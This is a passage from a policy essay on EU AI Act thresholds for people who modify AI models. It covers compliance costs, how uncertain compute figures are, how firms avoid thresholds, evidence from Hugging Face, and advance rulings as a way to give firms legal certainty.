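| Only 5 modifiers are dangerous, and each test catches the same share | €20 million | 3.5 | €5.7 million |

The €400,000 figure comes from *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which cites it as an upper estimate of the cost of bringing some AI systems and models into compliance with the EU AI Act. The paper also cites an estimate that the Act could add as much as 17% to development costs. A modifier whose duties cover only its own change should usually pay much less.

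The row in which the general test catches only 10 modifiers is more realistic than it may look, because a modifier counts as "caught" only if the law covers it and it complies. If 30 of the 40 dangerous modifiers are anonymous uploaders who ignore the law, only 10 change what they do. The 5 that exceed a compute threshold are probably companies with something to lose by breaking the law, so noncompliance wouldn't reduce a numerical test's count in the same way.

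In the table, the harm that each extra catch has to prevent ranges from €57,000 to €5.7 million, a factor of 100. The harm that a dangerous modification causes could vary even more. If a modification produces sexual images of a few people, a court might value the damage at €20,000, which leaves out much of what the victims suffer. A modification with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a €10 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of €10 million. The general test fails in every row if the harm is €20,000 and passes in every row if it is €10 million.

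The size of the harm therefore matters more than the price of legal advice, but it is the input with the least evidence. People who seem to disagree about legal certainty may really disagree about how dangerous modified models are. Someone who expects mostly small harms should prefer the numerical test, even if it misses nine out of ten dangerous changes, or no test at all.

Better information could also improve the number. The experiment proposed in the previous section would cost about $1.6 million, less than a tenth of what the 2,000 firms spend on advice. If it helped lawmakers write a more detailed rule that caught 20 dangerous modifiers instead of 5, the general test would catch only 20 more than that rule for its €20 million, or €1 million each.

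### How certain is a number?

The calculation's assumption that checking a number takes almost no effort may not hold under the EU's rule, because a modifier first needs the compute used to train the original model, and developers often don't publish it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined the models on Hugging Face with more than 5,000 downloads. Only 179 of them (3.4%) had a published training time, and 414 (7.9%) had a published number of chips. Estimating compute from hardware requires both, so this method works for at most one in 29 of these models.

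Large developers have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, reported 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models many modifiers start from, averaged 30. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American developers have not directly reported training compute for their recent notable models.

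Outsiders can still estimate training compute. According to Stanford HAI, the research group Epoch AI works from the hardware, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If neither is possible, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, suggests that information on training data and compute is hard to find. The makers of the 39 language models it reviewed documented both poorly, although they documented architecture well. An estimate from benchmark scores might be several times too high or too low, and it is unclear whether a modifier who can do no better "can't estimate" the figure and has to use the Commission's much lower fallback threshold.

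Published figures can be imprecise too. The transparency index accepts compute figures with one significant digit, according to its guidance, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026). If a developer reports 3×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5×10^25 to 3.5×10^25, so a threshold of one third could be anywhere from 8.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. The language firm, at 1.2×10^25, is just above that range, but a firm that used 10^25 could not tell which side of the threshold it was on.

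The modifier's own compute is easier to find out, but estimates of it also vary. *Thomson* (2026) describes models made by further training existing ones, and reports the compute for each stage using the EU's hardware method. The larger model took about 4.6×10^23 FLOP, based on the chip utilisation the developers measured while training the smaller model. This estimate is 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% utilisation throughout. An error of that size is far outside the 30% margin the Commission allows.

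The developers also calculated an upper limit of 7.1×10^23 FLOP, which assumes that their chips ran at full speed the whole time. If even the upper limit is below the threshold, a modifier doesn't need a precise estimate. But the threshold depends on the original model. If that model's compute is unknown, the threshold is 3.3×10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk and 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with it. The developers would have exceeded the first about 14 times over but stayed well below the second. *Thomson* compares only the project's own training with the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, although the original model's compute counts towards that threshold too.

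Legal certainty also depends on whether successive changes add up, which remains an open question. If they do, a firm that updates its model every month with 3% of the original compute passes the one-third threshold in the twelfth month; otherwise, it never passes it.

Even a modifier with exact compute figures can't be sure of its legal position, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator and doesn't bind the courts. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls the threshold a "rule of thumb" for deciding whether a change is significant. In the guide's example of a modifier who becomes a provider, the change both exceeds one third and materially affects the model's generality or systemic risk. If both are required, the language firm could argue that it is out of scope despite its compute. The security firm can't be sure that it is out of scope, even though it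 is below the threshold.

Most of these problems affect only firms near the threshold. The hospital is below it by a factor of more than 80,000, so no plausible error in either figure could put it in scope. The same is true of most people who upload a derivative. Unless a court adopts a broader reading of the Act, a numerical threshold gives them near-certainty that they are out of scope, at almost no cost. The firms left in doubt have mostly spent a lot on training and can afford a lawyer. This is a strong practical argument for some kind of numerical threshold, even one that is a weak indicator of risk.

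### Avoiding the threshold

Clear rules also make it easier for companies to work out how to avoid them. Yew and colleagues study "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They use the term for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. Companies can aim to fall outside a law's scope, qualify for an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties.

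Companies in other industries have designed products to fall under looser rules. Yew and colleagues report that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 to count as a light truck, a category that faced looser environmental rules in the United States.

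A modifier has several comparable options:

| Way to stay out of scope | Possible remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training just below the threshold | Let the regulator designate models below it | The regulator has to find the model first |
| Split the work between firms or training runs | Add up the compute of connected firms and successive runs | Unconnected firms may keep no shared records |
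| Distil a model instead of fine-tuning it | Add an allowance for the compute saved | Estimates of the saving vary widely |
| Use techniques that the rule does not count | Ignore choices made mainly to avoid the rule | Someone has to judge the firm's purpose |

If the language firm cut its training from 1.2×10^25 to 9.9×10^24 FLOP, it would avoid the duties and save about $2 million, and its model would probably be only slightly worse. For small models, the duties could cost more than the training. A third of 10^23 FLOP costs about $33,000 at the prices used earlier, so even a €40,000 compliance bill would exceed that.

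Stopping training early to stay below a compute threshold isn't always wrong. A lawmaker who sets a threshold accepts that firms below it have no duties, and a firm that trains less has usually changed the model less. Stopping early becomes a problem when it doesn't reduce the danger, for example if the firm has already removed the model's refusals at the start of training.

The simplest remedy is to require a modifier to add up the compute from all its changes to a model, and to treat companies under common control as one modifier. Neither rule helps if independent firms take turns modifying the model, unless each firm passes on the model with a record of the compute it used. A law could require that record without regulating the firms in any other way.

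Allowances for compute-saving techniques are harder to design. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of training a large one from scratch. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute and recommend that regulators take the saving into account. Suppose the threshold for modifying our base model is 10^25 FLOP, and a modifier expands the model using 7×10^24 FLOP of further training. Adjusting for a 20% saving gives 8.8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while adjusting for 76% gives 2.9×10^25, which is well above it. The adjustment makes the rule harder to avoid, but modifiers can no longer tell whether they are in scope just by counting FLOP. A regulator would need to publish a fixed allowance for each technique and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

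A general anti-avoidance clause covers methods that nobody has listed. EU tax law requires member states to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and whose main purposes include a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. Under a similar clause for modifiers, regulators could ignore a division of work between companies if its only purpose was to stay below the threshold. This would bring back some judgement, but mainly for firms that had arranged their affairs around the threshold, so the hospital would not be affected.

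The clause would be harder to apply to a modifier's choice of technique, because modifiers have good reasons to prefer methods that use little compute. A firm that adds tools and scaffolding instead of training the model further may only want to save money. If those changes are dangerous, the law should cover them directly, whatever the firm's motive.

The European Commission can already designate models as having systemic risk, but a regulator can designate a model only once it knows about it. To help regulators learn about modified models sooner, a law could require hosting sites and upstream developers to report those that show warning signs from a published list.

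Finally, the threshold needs regular review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that legal thresholds stay fixed while the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years. As Pistillo and Villalobos note, the Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold through delegated acts, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the bill's thresholds from January 2027.

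Frequent changes to the compute threshold would reduce the legal certainty that justifies having one. Reviewing it on a fixed date, giving a year's notice of any change, and exempting training runs that have already begun would preserve most of that certainty.

### How modifiers have responded so far

Nobody has measured how often modifiers avoid the EU's rules. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act and supported their predictions mostly with examples from other fields. Economists detect avoidance of tax thresholds by looking for unusually many people just below them. Regulators could do the same with compute, but they have no figures to examine because modifiers below the EU threshold don't have to report anything. Williams and colleagues suggest that light duties such as registration could help regulators learn more about who modifies models. Even a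 voluntary survey of large modifiers would help.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how developers have reacted. The researchers collected 4.2 million documentation pages ("cards") for the models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, more than a million discussions, and about 73 million records of changes. They searched these for the AI Act's names and number, and two people sorted the matches by hand. The data runs to September 2026, about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

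Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act, as did 41 discussions and 132 change records. Of those cards, 1,012 were model cards, and 955 of these contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. Typically, the owner wrote a sentence or two claiming that the model complied or telling users that compliance was up to them. Few owners explained how they had complied.

Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned that the model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold was 10^23 FLOP. That figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. The owner may still have reached the right conclusion, but the error shows how easily people can mistake an indicative number for a legal rule.

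In another case, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, withdrew them partly to prepare for the Act. This is the study's clearest sign that the law has made fewer models available. But the owner also wanted to tidy up its range, and the models were its own rather than modified versions of someone else's.

The discussions included 15 reports of alleged violations. One user opened ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases. A regulator relying on the public to find dangerous derivatives would have received very little useful information.

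Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that compliance documentation on the site is insufficient, and propose automatic checks and templates. The low count doesn't establish this for modifiers, because under the one-third threshold nearly everyone who uploads a derivative has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. We should therefore expect few mentions even if everyone is obeying the law. The researchers also caution that neither compliance nor a breach can be inferred from whether a mention is present.

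The study is also limited to public pages in English, and it misses people who follow the rules without naming the Act. It doesn't separate modifiers from original developers. Because it is a single snapshot, it can't show whether behaviour changed when the duties or the fines began. It also can't count the models that people decided not to publish because of the law, which is the chilling effect that opponents of regulation fear most.

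*Thomson* shows that some modifiers keep better records than those cards suggest. Its compute log for a related model includes a 15-minute trial of abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, on eight chips. The trial used about 4.9×10^18 FLOP, roughly four times as much as the individual in our example did. CMS advises modifiers to keep such records even when they are below the threshold, so they can explain why they are not providers.

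To measure a chilling effect, researchers could compare modifiers in the EU with similar ones elsewhere, before and after August 2026, and ask firms about projects they dropped. The EU's current rule is a poor test case because it covers so few modifiers. Finding no effect would suggest that high numerical thresholds don't deter modifiers, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a general test would.

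### Making a general test more certain

Published guidance can reduce the cost of a general test. In the calculation above, the €20 million came from 2,000 firms that couldn't tell whether the law covered them. If guidance let 1,800 of them work this out for themselves, the test would still catch the same 40 modifiers, but the cost would fall to €2 million. Each extra modifier caught would then need to prevent only €57,000 of harm to justify the cost.

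Publishing a list of examples is probably the easiest way to give modifiers legal certainty. The most useful examples would cover common changes to powerful models, such as fine-tuning on a company's own documents, and explain which facts would change whether the modifier is in scope. For example, the authority might state that a hospital is out of scope if it fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and a standard test shows that the model still refuses dangerous requests. The examples need to include reasons because the next modifier's case will differ slightly. The authority should also state that the list is not complete.

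Unusual cases need a different tool, the advance ruling, in which a firm describes what it plans to do and the authority says whether the law will apply. Tax authorities have long offered these. In Kaplow's terms, a ruling gives a standard its content before the firm acts, which removes much of a rule's advantage over a standard. If the authority publishes its rulings without the firms' names, each one also serves as an example for other firms, and the standard slowly becomes more like a detailed rule.

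The workload looks manageable if few modifiers need to apply. If the makers of 1% of the roughly 424,000 derivatives in Hugging Face's table applied, and each request took ten hours to process, the authority would need about 25 staff for a year. It could reduce the workload by accepting requests only about the most capable original models. A deadline for the authority's answer would matter more than a low fee, because a firm that waits six months may lose its market.

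A ruling should protect a firm from penalties if the firm gave accurate information and did what it said it would do. The ruling would not necessarily bind a court that later hears a damages claim. Firms might describe their plans selectively, so the protection should end if a firm left out something important. People who deliberately remove a model's refusals are unlikely to apply for a ruling, but their cases are clear enough without one.

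Since a firm can't test a model before training it, the authority would often have to attach conditions to its ruling. Before spending $1.5 million, the security firm could ask whether a model trained to find software flaws would be in scope. The authority might answer that the firm will be out of scope if the finished model scores below a stated level on a named hacking test, or if the firm keeps the weights private and checks its customers. The firm would then know, before training, how the law would treat each possible result.
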